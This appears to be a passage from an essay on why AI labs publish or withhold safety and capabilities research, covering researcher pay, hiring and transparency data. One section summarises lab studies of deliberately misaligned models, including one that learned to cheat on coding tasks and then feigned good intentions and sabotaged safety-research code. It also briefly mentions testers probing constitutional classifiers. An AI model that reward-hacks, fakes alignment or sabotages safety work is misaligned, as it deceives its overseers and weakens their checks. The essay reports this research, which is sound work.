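Competition for researchers can also make papers more expensive to write. If two researchers are each worth $3 million a year to a lab, a paper that takes them both a month costs the lab $500,000. If competition doubles the value of their time, the same paper costs $1 million. A lab could therefore publish less when researchers become scarcer, without intending to hide its results or its researchers. AI models that can draft papers should reduce this cost, making lack of time a less convincing excuse if labs still leave harmless results unpublished.

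### Separating danger and law from hiring

If danger, principle and law decide what labs publish, a change in hiring conditions alone should make little difference. Cases where hiring researchers became harder or easier while the law and the danger of the results stayed the same can therefore help test this view.

Apple's decision in 2016 to let its AI researchers publish counts against the view that danger, principle and law decide what is published. No new law required the change, and a paper on artificial training images was no safer to publish in December than in January. Apple's need to hire academics explains the change better. But Apple was opening up ordinary AI research, so the case doesn't show how a lab treats results it considers dangerous.

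MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy also fits the view poorly, although danger was one of the main reasons for it. Soares wrote that secrecy would make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers and to raise money, and that such difficulties were "why we didn't adopt this policy" years earlier for most of MIRI's research. MIRI already feared helping capabilities research before 2018, and had checked an earlier mathematical result for danger before releasing it. By 2018 it had more money and saw less need to persuade outsiders. It had also found research that good engineers from many backgrounds could do, whereas before it had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. The fear explains why MIRI wanted secrecy, but money, and perhaps hiring, affected when it could adopt it.

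A lab's principles can also depend on its need to attract and retain researchers. Researchers choose a lab partly for what it promises, and some have resigned when they thought it had broken its promises. From outside, a lab that follows a principle to retain staff would look much like one that follows it out of conviction.

Meta's very large offers to researchers in the summer of 2025 provide a better test, because within weeks they made some researchers much more expensive to keep. Papers on interpretability did not become more dangerous in that time, and neither SB 53 nor the European code required or prohibited their publication. If labs began to release fewer of these papers, or to remove the names of researchers whom Meta might want, competition for staff would be the most likely cause. The comparison would have to allow for papers already under way. Growing commercial rivalry could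 also have made the labs more secretive, so the most informative papers would be those that rivals could not use to improve their products.

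## Do AI researchers still give up pay for the right to publish?

Stern found that biologists in the late 1990s accepted lower pay to publish. The view that labs publish safety work to attract researchers depends on AI researchers still accepting a similar tradeoff, after years of enormous pay increases. If they no longer do, a lab that already pays high salaries can keep its research secret for little or no extra pay, as we would expect if competition makes labs publish less.

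### What PhD students said they would need

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for jobs to choose among hypothetical offers, some of which paid more but did not allow publishing. The choices showed how much extra pay each candidate would require in exchange for giving up publishing, including candidates who would never take such a job in practice. Stern could observe only offers that employers had made.

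Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015) reported that the median candidate wanted 18% more pay to work for an employer that kept results secret. That is equivalent to accepting about 15% less to work for one that allowed publishing, which is close to Stern's estimate for jobs outside universities. But 24% of the candidates wanted nothing extra. Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, more than a third would have given up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would have refused to give it up at almost any price.

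When answers vary this much, an average says little about what secrecy costs an employer. Suppose ten candidates would need the following extra pay to stop publishing:

0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 21%, 30%, 40%, 60%, and no price high enough

These invented figures also have a median of 18%. A secretive lab that pays everyone the same needs to offer only 5% extra to fill three jobs, but 40% extra to fill eight. It can't hire all ten researchers at any salary. The cost of secrecy therefore depends on how many researchers the secretive labs want, and on whether they want the ones who would require the most extra pay.

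Labs probably do want the researchers who care most about publishing. Candidates who trained at leading institutions or rated their own ability highly wanted more pay to give up publishing, and they also expected higher salaries wherever they worked. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a survey of 1,400 life scientists, Sauermann and Roach (2011) concluded that more able scientists are no cheaper to hire than others if they can publish, and more expensive if they can't. Letting its best researchers publish may therefore not lower a lab's salary costs, but it keeps the lab from having to pay them even more or losing them.

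Based on the same survey, Sauermann and Roach suggest in *The Price of Silence* that a company could keep its results secret cheaply by recruiting people who care little about publishing, some of whom seemed to regard it as a burden. But these people also tended to be less able. They add that a company is unlikely to recruit top scientists without offering them the chance to publish.

Candidates who cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society would give up more pay to publish than those who cared more about money. Many safety researchers say they chose the field to reduce harm, so they may well be among those who would give up the most. But neither survey singled out people who worked on AI, let alone on safety. The salaries were also hypothetical, and students can turn those down more easily than real ones.

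Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine-learning research centre at Berkeley, said in Bloomberg's *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015) that the chance to keep publishing and stay in the scientific community was the most important factor for top students choosing a job. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, a 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders advised universities that industry research jobs attract people for roughly 20% less pay if they allow publication. That figure is about the size of Stern's discount and is not a new measurement of what AI researchers will accept.

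### Whether a published paper leads to a job

Some scientists publish mainly to get a better job. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tests whether this works in computer science. It matches researchers who published at 89 conferences with the job histories they posted on a professional networking site, to follow the careers of about 150,000 people up to 2023. It focuses mainly on moves to six "top firms" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), which do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

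About 5% of people who finished a doctorate in 2005 worked at one of these six firms three years later, compared with 11% of those who finished in 2020. The share in tenure-track posts, university jobs that can become permanent, fell from 26% to 15%.

Researchers with more AI papers were more likely to get jobs at the six firms. But able people would probably write more papers and get better jobs even if recruiters never read a paper. To separate the effect of publication from that of ability, Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2020. ICLR, a leading AI conference, makes public both accepted and rejected papers, along with the referees' scores.

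Three or four referees score each ICLR paper from 1 to 10, and a 6 means the paper barely deserves acceptance. Most papers that averaged above 6.5 were accepted, and most below 5 were not. Between those scores, the decision depended partly on luck, such as which editor handled the paper. When another large AI conference gave some papers to a second editor in 2014, the second editor rejected 60% of those the first had accepted.

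Miserocchi and colleagues set aside authors who already worked at one of the six firms in the year before the conference. They then used the referees' scores, along with each author's age, education, earlier papers and past jobs, to estimate the probability *p* that the conference would accept the author's paper. Each accepted author counted once, and each rejected author received a weight of

p / (1 − p)

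A rejected author who had a 75% chance of acceptance therefore counts as three people, and one who had a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. The researchers adjusted the weights until the rejected group had the same average characteristics as the accepted group, then compared the share of each group that moved to a top firm. If 10% of the accepted authors and 5% of the reweighted rejected authors worked at a top firm two years later, the estimated effect of acceptance would be 5 percentage points, since nobody in either group had worked at one the year before the conference.

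The estimates were about 3 percentage points after one year and 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates), reaching 9.4 points in the third year.

These estimates assume that if the conference had rejected the accepted authors, they would have had careers like those of similar authors whom it did reject. Nobody can observe this directly. The two groups had matching records of employment at top firms in the three years before the conference, but this is only slight reassurance because the weights forced them to match. Even after weighting, the accepted papers had somewhat higher average scores (6.54 compared with 6.16). If they were better in ways that recruiters could also recognise, the true effect of acceptance is smaller than estimated.

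Even a smaller effect would give a young researcher a good reason to want her work published. The study may understate what she loses when her employer blocks a paper, because recruiters can still read a paper that ICLR rejected but not one that the lab never releases.

But researchers who publish to get hired can lose that reason once they have the job. People at the six firms who published an AI paper in a given year were as likely as those who didn't to be at one of the six the following year. They were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to move to a university, when the usual chance was about 0.6%. Papers may therefore keep their career value mainly for people who might want to return to academia. The comparison can't show whether papers help rivals poach staff, because it counts someone who moves from Google to Meta as having stayed.

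### Pay and papers after a move to industry

Researchers who joined the six firms published much less afterwards. Miserocchi and colleagues compared them with researchers who moved to tenure-track posts, allowing for how much each person had published before. Five years after the move, those at the firms published about 57% fewer papers per year than the tenure-track group. The gap was about 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. The overall gap may be exaggerated, because people hoping to join one of these firms may have published unusually heavily just before they were hired. The firms' recruits also became more likely, relative to the tenure-track group, to write an AI paper that ranked among the most cited.

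*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026)「links」 people who had published academic papers to confidential American payroll records, and follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. After adjusting for inflation, the pay that put someone in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year, while in universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures are probably too low, because the records leave out stock options that researchers had not yet exercised.

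Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to move, which makes them more alike than movers and stayers would be. Three years later, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than if they had followed the same pattern as the academics. They were also producing more than six times as many patents and earning 63% more.

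Companies more likely paid these researchers extra because they valued their skills more than because they wanted them to stop publishing. Moving from a university to a company changes much more than the right to publish. Universities promote people for writing papers, while companies mostly reward them for improving products, so a researcher may publish less even if no one has refused her permission. Scientists in general also earned 23% more when they made the same move. If the extra pay were mainly compensation for lost papers, AI researchers would have to mind losing them nearly three times as much as other scientists do.

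The great majority of academic AI researchers stayed in academia each year, even as the pay they were turning down increased, which gives some support to the idea that people still sacrifice pay for open science. About 3.4% moved to industry each year by the end of the period, up from 2.2% about a decade earlier. Many of those who stayed must have had other reasons, such as job security, students, or the freedom to choose their own problems, which Stern's biologists also seemed to value.

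Patents may have replaced papers for some of those who left. *The Price of Silence* suggests that scientists who publish for recognition could accept patents instead if their peers come to respect patents, but that scientists who want everyone to be able to use their results probably would not. Safety researchers who want other labs to adopt their methods are in the second group.

Both datasets end before the current contest for AI researchers. Akcigit and colleagues have pay figures up to 2021 and studied job moves from 2004 to 2018. The job histories collected by Miserocchi and colleagues stop in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Sanders mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. That is more than twenty times the 2021 threshold for the top 1%, even after inflation. The earlier findings may not apply to people who receive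 such offers, but they may still apply to the many more who don't.

### The fall in DeepMind's hiring ratio

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reported in August 2026 that in the second quarter of 2023 Google DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. DeepMind's publication rules became stricter over the same period, so Zeki's researchers suggested that the two changes were linked.

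If they are right, researchers cared enough about publishing to leave DeepMind, or turn it down, when publishing there became harder. However, the ratio of arrivals to departures can fall even if no more people leave. If a lab hires 600 people in a year and loses 50, its ratio is 12 to 1. If it hires 100 the next year and again loses 50, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. Fast-growing companies also tend to have high ratios, and DeepMind was growing more slowly than its newer rivals. Its research and engineering staff had increased by about 27% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic.

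The timing is also hard to judge because the published figures give the ratio only at the start and end of a period of more than three years. The Financial Times described the new rules in April 2025, about two years into that period. If the ratio had mostly fallen by then, the rules could explain little of the change. A sudden drop soon after they took effect would be much better evidence that they mattered. Zeki also sells this kind of analysis, and Zeki Data (2025) advertised its data as the most accurate of its kind ever created. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but Zeki has only suggested an explanation for them, not tested it.

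DeepMind's researchers had other reasons to leave, including rivals' offers of cash and shares and the lab's turn towards products. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had thought they were joining a research lab. Current and former employees also described frustration at falling behind, and one engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for long periods. Others objected to Google's contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, said the contract triggered his resignation in June 2026. Nobody quoted in the article mentioned the publication rules.

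That silence isn't conclusive, since people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times in 2025 that the reviews contributed to some departures. But other evidence also suggests that rival labs attracted people for reasons unrelated to DeepMind's rules. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that for every engineer who moved from Anthropic to DeepMind, almost eleven moved the other way. The article appeared in June, two months after the rules became public, so many of those moves had probably happened before most outsiders knew about the rules. OpenAI was also losing engineers to Anthropic, at a ratio of eight to one.

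A better test is where people went. If they left mainly to publish, we would expect them to have chosen employers that published more. Zeki found that 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Neither Anthropic, the most popular choice, nor OpenAI offered much freedom to publish new training methods.

The more open labs didn't gain the most staff either. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Meta had the lowest ratio even though it had for years published much of its research and let anyone download its Llama models. (Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI units in October 2025, which would have lowered its ratio.) In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where DeepMind's share of hires fell from 49% to 18.6%, Mistral and Anthropic gained the most. Mistral, a French lab, lets anyone download many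 of its models, but Anthropic keeps its models private, so recruits in the region didn't consistently prefer openness.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that most people left DeepMind in order to publish. They are weaker evidence about safety researchers, because Zeki's published figures do not separate them from everyone else and they might have expected more freedom at Anthropic. Also, some of the other 40% of leavers founded companies, where they could set their own publication rules.

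### New labs that advertise openness

Some of these new companies have made openness part of their appeal. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, said at its launch in February 2025 that "science is better when shared" and that it would often publish technical posts, papers and code. That summer, WIRED reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen of the lab's staff with very large offers and that none had accepted.

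These refusals are weaker evidence than they seem that researchers will give up pay to work somewhere open, because the people who refused also owned part of a new company and had just chosen to work with one another. Some of them later changed their minds. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The lab had not become secretive in the meantime, so its openness was not enough to keep them.

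A lab can also call itself open without promising its researchers the right to publish. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 and founded Reflection AI, which presents itself as an open alternative to the leading labs. Laskin told TechCrunch in October 2025 that the company would let the public use its trained models but would keep most of its training data and methods private. Researchers at such a lab have the satisfaction of seeing others build on their work, but no promise that they can publish a paper on how they did it or what they found wrong with it.

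### How very high pay changes the wish to publish

How much extra a highly paid researcher would want for giving up publishing depends on how quickly additional money loses its value to her. Suppose a researcher could earn $200,000 at a lab that allows publishing, and would want 18% more, or $236,000, to work at one that doesn't. The table shows how much the second lab would have to offer if her pay at the first were higher, under three assumptions about what money is worth to her.

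| Pay at the open lab | Every dollar is worth the same | Every 1% rise is worth the same | Satisfaction from money has a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $236,000 | $236,000 | $236,000 |
| $1 million | $1.036 million | $1.18 million | $4.2 million |
| $5 million | $5.036 million | $5.9 million | No amount is enough |

The last column assumes that her satisfaction from pay *w*, in millions of dollars, is −1/*w*, which rises with pay but never goes above zero. She accepts the secretive lab's offer only if

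1/(secret pay) < 1/(open pay) − 0.76

where 0.76 is the value that makes her want $236,000 in the original case. Once her pay at the open lab passes about $1.3 million, the right-hand side is negative and no salary can satisfy the condition. She already has almost everything that money can give her, so the right to publish outweighs any raise. The formula is only an illustration, but it describes how very high pay could produce researchers like those in Sauermann and Roach's survey who would not give up publishing at virtually any price.

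High pay also changes who applies. Before the boom in AI salaries, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science* that doctoral students who preferred jobs in industry had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities. Their later survey found that people who cared more about money would give up publishing for less money. Higher salaries will therefore probably attract more people who don't much mind secrecy, while making a lab's existing researchers rich enough to insist on publishing.

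New hires can soon outnumber existing staff. At Anthropic's reported growth rate of 152% a year, people who joined within the past year make up at least 60% of the research and engineering staff. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers would give up pay to publish, and the lab hires 150 more, of whom 45 would do the same. The share willing to give up pay falls from 60% to 42%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the number willing has risen from 60 to 105. In a survey of the whole staff, researchers would seem to have stopped caring about publishing, but managers would face more complaints about blocked papers than before.

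High pay has not removed researchers' wish to speak publicly. In November 2026, researchers at DeepMind were asking for release from their confidentiality agreements, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. But they wanted this freedom in addition to their salaries, so their request doesn't show that they would accept lower pay to get it. To measure how much pay AI researchers give up for the right to publish, someone would have to compare the offers that the same person received from labs with different publication rules, as Stern did for biologists. It would be especially useful to study safety researchers separately, and to ask whether they could publish bad news about their employer's products as well as whether they could publish at all.

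The existing evidence makes it likely that some AI researchers would still give up a good deal of pay to publish, and that many others would give up none. A lab can let researchers publish if they would otherwise leave and their results would do little harm to the business, and keep other researchers' work private if they don't mind secrecy. If safety researchers are more likely than their colleagues to insist on publishing, a lab that does this will release a larger share of its safety research than of its other work, even if its managers never decided to favour safety.

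## Is safety research published more fully than capabilities research?

People outside the labs can't directly observe what share of their safety research or capabilities research the labs publish. They can count published papers, compare labs with universities (which have less reason to keep results secret), and look at what labs disclose about how they train their models.

### Safety papers as a share of published papers

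The largest count is by Strauss and colleagues, who collected papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. To find the safety papers, they searched for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "evaluation", then had a language model check the title and abstract of each match.

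| | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 383 | 2,157 | 2,540 | 15% |
| Universities | 795 | 6,104 | 6,899 | 12% |
| Both | 1,178 | 8,261 | 9,439 | 12% |

Strauss and colleagues label the second column "All Generative AI", but it must exclude the safety papers for the figures to add up to their total of 9,439. Taking the label literally would give 18% for companies and 13% for universities. When they published the study in *IEEE Access* in 2026, they kept the totals but called the 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research.

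Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also did a count in which a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four is half a paper for OpenAI. In that count, safety makes up 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Companies devote a slightly larger share of their published output to safety than universities do, but the difference is small enough that a different definition of safety could eliminate it. "Reliability" includes much work on making products function properly, which a company would want to do even if it had no interest in safety. The non-safety papers would also include some that aren't capabilities research, such as applications of language models to medicine or finance.

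The company figure also mostly reflects Google DeepMind, which accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after the adjustment for authorship. Microsoft accounts for 369, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for just over 60 each. Meta's number is probably too low, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website. If OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped publishing safety research, the companies' overall share would have fallen by only a few percentage points.

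### Trends by company and topic

Several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Google DeepMind's output fell most steeply. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons and was also shifting from pure research to products. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The three universities had no commercial AI product to protect, so part of the decline probably has another cause, such as recent papers that the database had not yet recorded.

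The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and pre-release testing. They published less and less on ethics and bias, and little on policy, harm from products already in use, or the safety of AI agents. In the journal version, Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and concern about existential risk for the neglect of problems such as bias.

The commercial explanation fits some of the details well. After the adjustment for authorship, the universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall. They published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical uses to the companies' 9. But on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the counts were almost equal, at 28 and 24. A company that makes its model more accurate can sell it to more people, whereas a study of how its model spreads misinformation mainly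 gives critics material to quote. These counts are small and come from keyword searches, and we can't tell from them whether a company never did the work or did it without publishing it.

### Why the share of papers is not enough

It is easy to confuse the share of a lab's published papers that concern safety with the share of its completed safety work that it publishes. Suppose two labs each publish 30 safety papers and 170 capabilities papers, so safety makes up 15% of what each publishes. All figures in this example are invented.

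| | Safety results completed | Safety results published | Capabilities results completed | Capabilities results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40 | 30 (75%) | 850 | 170 (20%) |
| Lab B | 300 | 30 (10%) | 200 | 170 (85%) |

A hypothetical Lab A publishes most of its safety research and keeps most of its capabilities research private, while Lab B does the reverse. An outsider with a complete list of both labs' papers could not tell which lab follows which policy, because the list does not show how much research each lab left unpublished.

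To compare the two publication rates, one would also need to know how much of the completed work concerned safety. Let *p* be safety's share of published papers and *q* its share of completed results. Then

safety publication rate / capabilities publication rate = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

If safety makes up 15% of both a lab's published work (*p*) and its completed work (*q*), the lab publishes safety and capabilities results at the same rate. If *p* stays at 15% but *q* is 5%, the lab publishes safety results at about 3.4 times the rate of capabilities results. If *q* is 30%, it publishes them at about 0.4 times the rate.

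One could guess *q* by assuming that companies do the same mix of research as universities and that universities publish nearly everything they finish. By Strauss and colleagues' figures, companies would then publish safety research about 1.4 times as fully as their other research. But there is little reason to think the mix is the same. Companies exist to build better models, which should make safety a smaller share of their research than of universities' and the true ratio higher than 1.4. But some labs have large safety teams with access to models that academics can't study, which would raise safety's share and lower the ratio.

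Safety seems to be a fairly small part of the work, at least at OpenAI, judging by what is known about resources. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which was studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount. Computing power is a poor measure of how many results a team completes, though, since a safety experiment on an existing model can use far less of it than training a new model.

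### Which safety topics suit a company

Delaney and colleagues tried to account for unpublished work by asking which kinds of safety research a company would want to do anyway. They considered three incentives: gaining a reputation for safety, which attracts customers and talented staff, complying with regulation, and making products more useful. They left out the values of companies' leaders and employees because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics.

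The table compares these incentives with the number of papers published on six of the topics. The counts come from the 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer illegal outputs | Much more helpful models |
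| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Impresses technical recruits | Helps explain decisions, but could encourage stricter rules | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Fewer public failures | Needed for cars or surgery | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Good if the model passes | Increasingly required | Some lessons for capabilities |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | May alarm people | May lead to new rules or legal liability | Little |
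| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Known mainly to experts | No relevant rules | Could allow wider use |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers, or 63%. Human feedback has strong commercial benefits, so its place at the top is no surprise. Interpretability is harder to explain this way because customers rarely notice it. Delaney and colleagues thought that its reputational benefit would come mostly through hiring, since technically skilled people can recognise good interpretability work. This supports the view that labs publish to attract researchers, but they also suggested that Anthropic, which wrote most of these papers, may have done so because of its own values and history rather than any incentive that companies share.

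The count omits some relevant work. Delaney and colleagues included only papers, and found many of them by searching titles for keywords. They found none on multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from interactions between AI systems. Yet DeepMind had a team working on games between AI systems and had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for how well they cooperate. Delaney and colleagues missed this work because its titles lacked the right keywords, its first authors worked elsewhere, or DeepMind's website did not link to it.

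### Deliberately misaligned models after 2024

Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study how the behaviour arises and whether safety methods remove it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep avoiding this work, although they thought that Anthropic, which pioneered it, might continue. The work earns nothing directly and could frighten the public. It could also make a company easier to sue for negligence when its product goes wrong, because the company had already shown how that kind of product can fail.

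In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it, and three did. OpenAI published a similar study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers trained models to give bad advice on one narrow subject, such as car maintenance, and the models then began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers found an internal pattern linked to the misbehavior and largely reversed the misbehavior with a little more training.

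In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on the kind of tasks Anthropic used for its products. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sometimes pretended to have good intentions and sabotaged code meant for safety research. These examples don't show how common such papers have become, but at least two labs now publish them.

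The incentives may have changed. By 2025, developers were finding that ordinary commercial models cheated on programming tests, so understanding why had become useful to the business. Delaney and colleagues also left what researchers want out of the incentives they considered. If a lab's best safety researchers want to study deceptive models and tell other labs what they learn, the lab has a reason to let them. A critic such as Sacks could reply that labs publish these papers because the findings are frightening.

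These papers also carry little commercial risk because the lab doesn't sell the misbehaving model, as in the earlier example of repeating an experiment on a retired model.

### Safety research that stays private

Delaney and colleagues thought companies might withhold work on defending models against attack, and also methods for making models more honest, since honest models are more valuable. Companies may therefore have done much more work on robustness and honesty than on interpretability, though Delaney and colleagues counted ten papers on robustness, three on honesty and nineteen on interpretability.

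However, labs sometimes publish their defences. In early 2025 Anthropic published a paper on constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. The paper explained how to train them on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests, and reported that outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past them. Other labs could learn the method from the paper without getting a list of the attacks that worked best.

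Text watermarking is the clearest case of one lab withholding a safety method while another published a similar one. A text watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a program can detect but readers can't. It could help teachers catch cheating or platforms identify automated propaganda. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a watermarking tool that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, and that the tool had been ready for about a year. In an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to sales, saying that people could remove the watermark by running the text through another model and that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

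Two months later, Google DeepMind described its own text watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* and released the code. Google DeepMind had thus published the same kind of research that OpenAI kept private. OpenAI's secrecy was partial, because Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who designed its scheme, had explained the idea in a public lecture in 2022. But OpenAI kept back the finished tool and its test results, which would have been more useful for judging whether watermarks work.

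Staff accounts also indicate that some safety work stays private, though they differ on the reason. Bashkansky's remark that much of OpenAI's safety research had nowhere to go suggests that researchers lacked a suitable outlet. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the subjects he thought important. He added that some limits were reasonable in a company, and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules.

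Neither Bashkansky nor Brundage gives a figure for how much safety research goes unpublished, and each had a reason to mention the problem. Bashkansky was announcing a blog intended to solve it, and Brundage was explaining his move to independent work. Researchers who have never had trouble publishing seldom write about that, and those still bound by confidentiality can't describe the results their employer withheld. The accounts are therefore good evidence that unpublished safety research exists, but very weak evidence of how much there is.

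Work that a lab doesn't publish can still reach its competitors. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. A safety researcher who mainly wants other labs to fix a problem may be satisfied with this arrangement. But academics and regulators don't automatically learn what the labs share, and the researcher gets no public credit that would help her find another job.

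### What companies disclose about their models

The evidence on capabilities is better, because outsiders can list the facts needed to understand how a company made a model, then check which of them it has disclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 13 companies, scoring each company's main model on 100 questions about how the company built it, what it can do, what risks it carries and how people use it.

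The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, who uses their models, and what effects that use has.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 2025 figure isn't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the questions for the first time and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for companies that didn't submit a report, such as Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher.

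Still, the new questions probably don't explain the whole fall. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. A harder test would more likely have lowered their scores by similar amounts. Meta had also released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. Despite its high score, AI21 Labs did not disclose how much computing power it had used to train its model, which it had disclosed the year before.

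Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found a similar pattern in a larger group of models. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 and made it fully open source for only 4. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. The leading labs have also stopped reporting how many parameters their models have. The largest reported count has stayed at around a trillion for three years, even though independent estimates of the computing power used in training have continued to rise.

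*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint, concludes that private AI companies valued at over $1 billion contribute negligibly to the scientific literature. A low paper count doesn't by itself show whether safety or capabilities work is missing. It may also reflect where companies choose to publish, as the absence of Anthropic's papers from OpenAlex did.

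### Disclosure and competition for researchers

The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle for transparency, whereas we would expect the labs that compete hardest for researchers to rank highest if that competition made companies more transparent. Wan and colleagues infer that these five companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. They also doubt that market forces will improve transparency on many of the most secretive topics. The three highest-scoring companies sell to businesses, which suggests that customers influenced disclosure more than job applicants did.

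The index's results are only weak evidence against the view that labs publish to attract researchers, because most of its questions are about a product rather than how free the people who made it are to publish. A researcher may care a great deal about her next paper but not about whether her employer reports its water use. DeepSeek was open about R1, yet it was in a group with Meta and Alibaba that averaged only 30 on the index.

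Companies in the index usually disclosed the results of tests for both capabilities and risks, but in both cases they often left out what an outsider would need to repeat the tests, such as the code and the exact questions. The index therefore also shows no simple contrast between open safety work and secret capabilities work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers. Commercial pressure can also delay safety information. Google was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

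The index includes a question about how a company divides its computing power among its teams. If labs answered it fully, outsiders could better estimate how much of the labs' research concerns safety, and therefore *q* in the earlier formula.

### What a model can do and how it was made

A lab can publish a lot about what its model can do without helping anyone build another one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, criticised the mass release and warned that it could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. Mathematicians can study the proofs in detail, but the proofs don't show rival labs how OpenAI trained the model.

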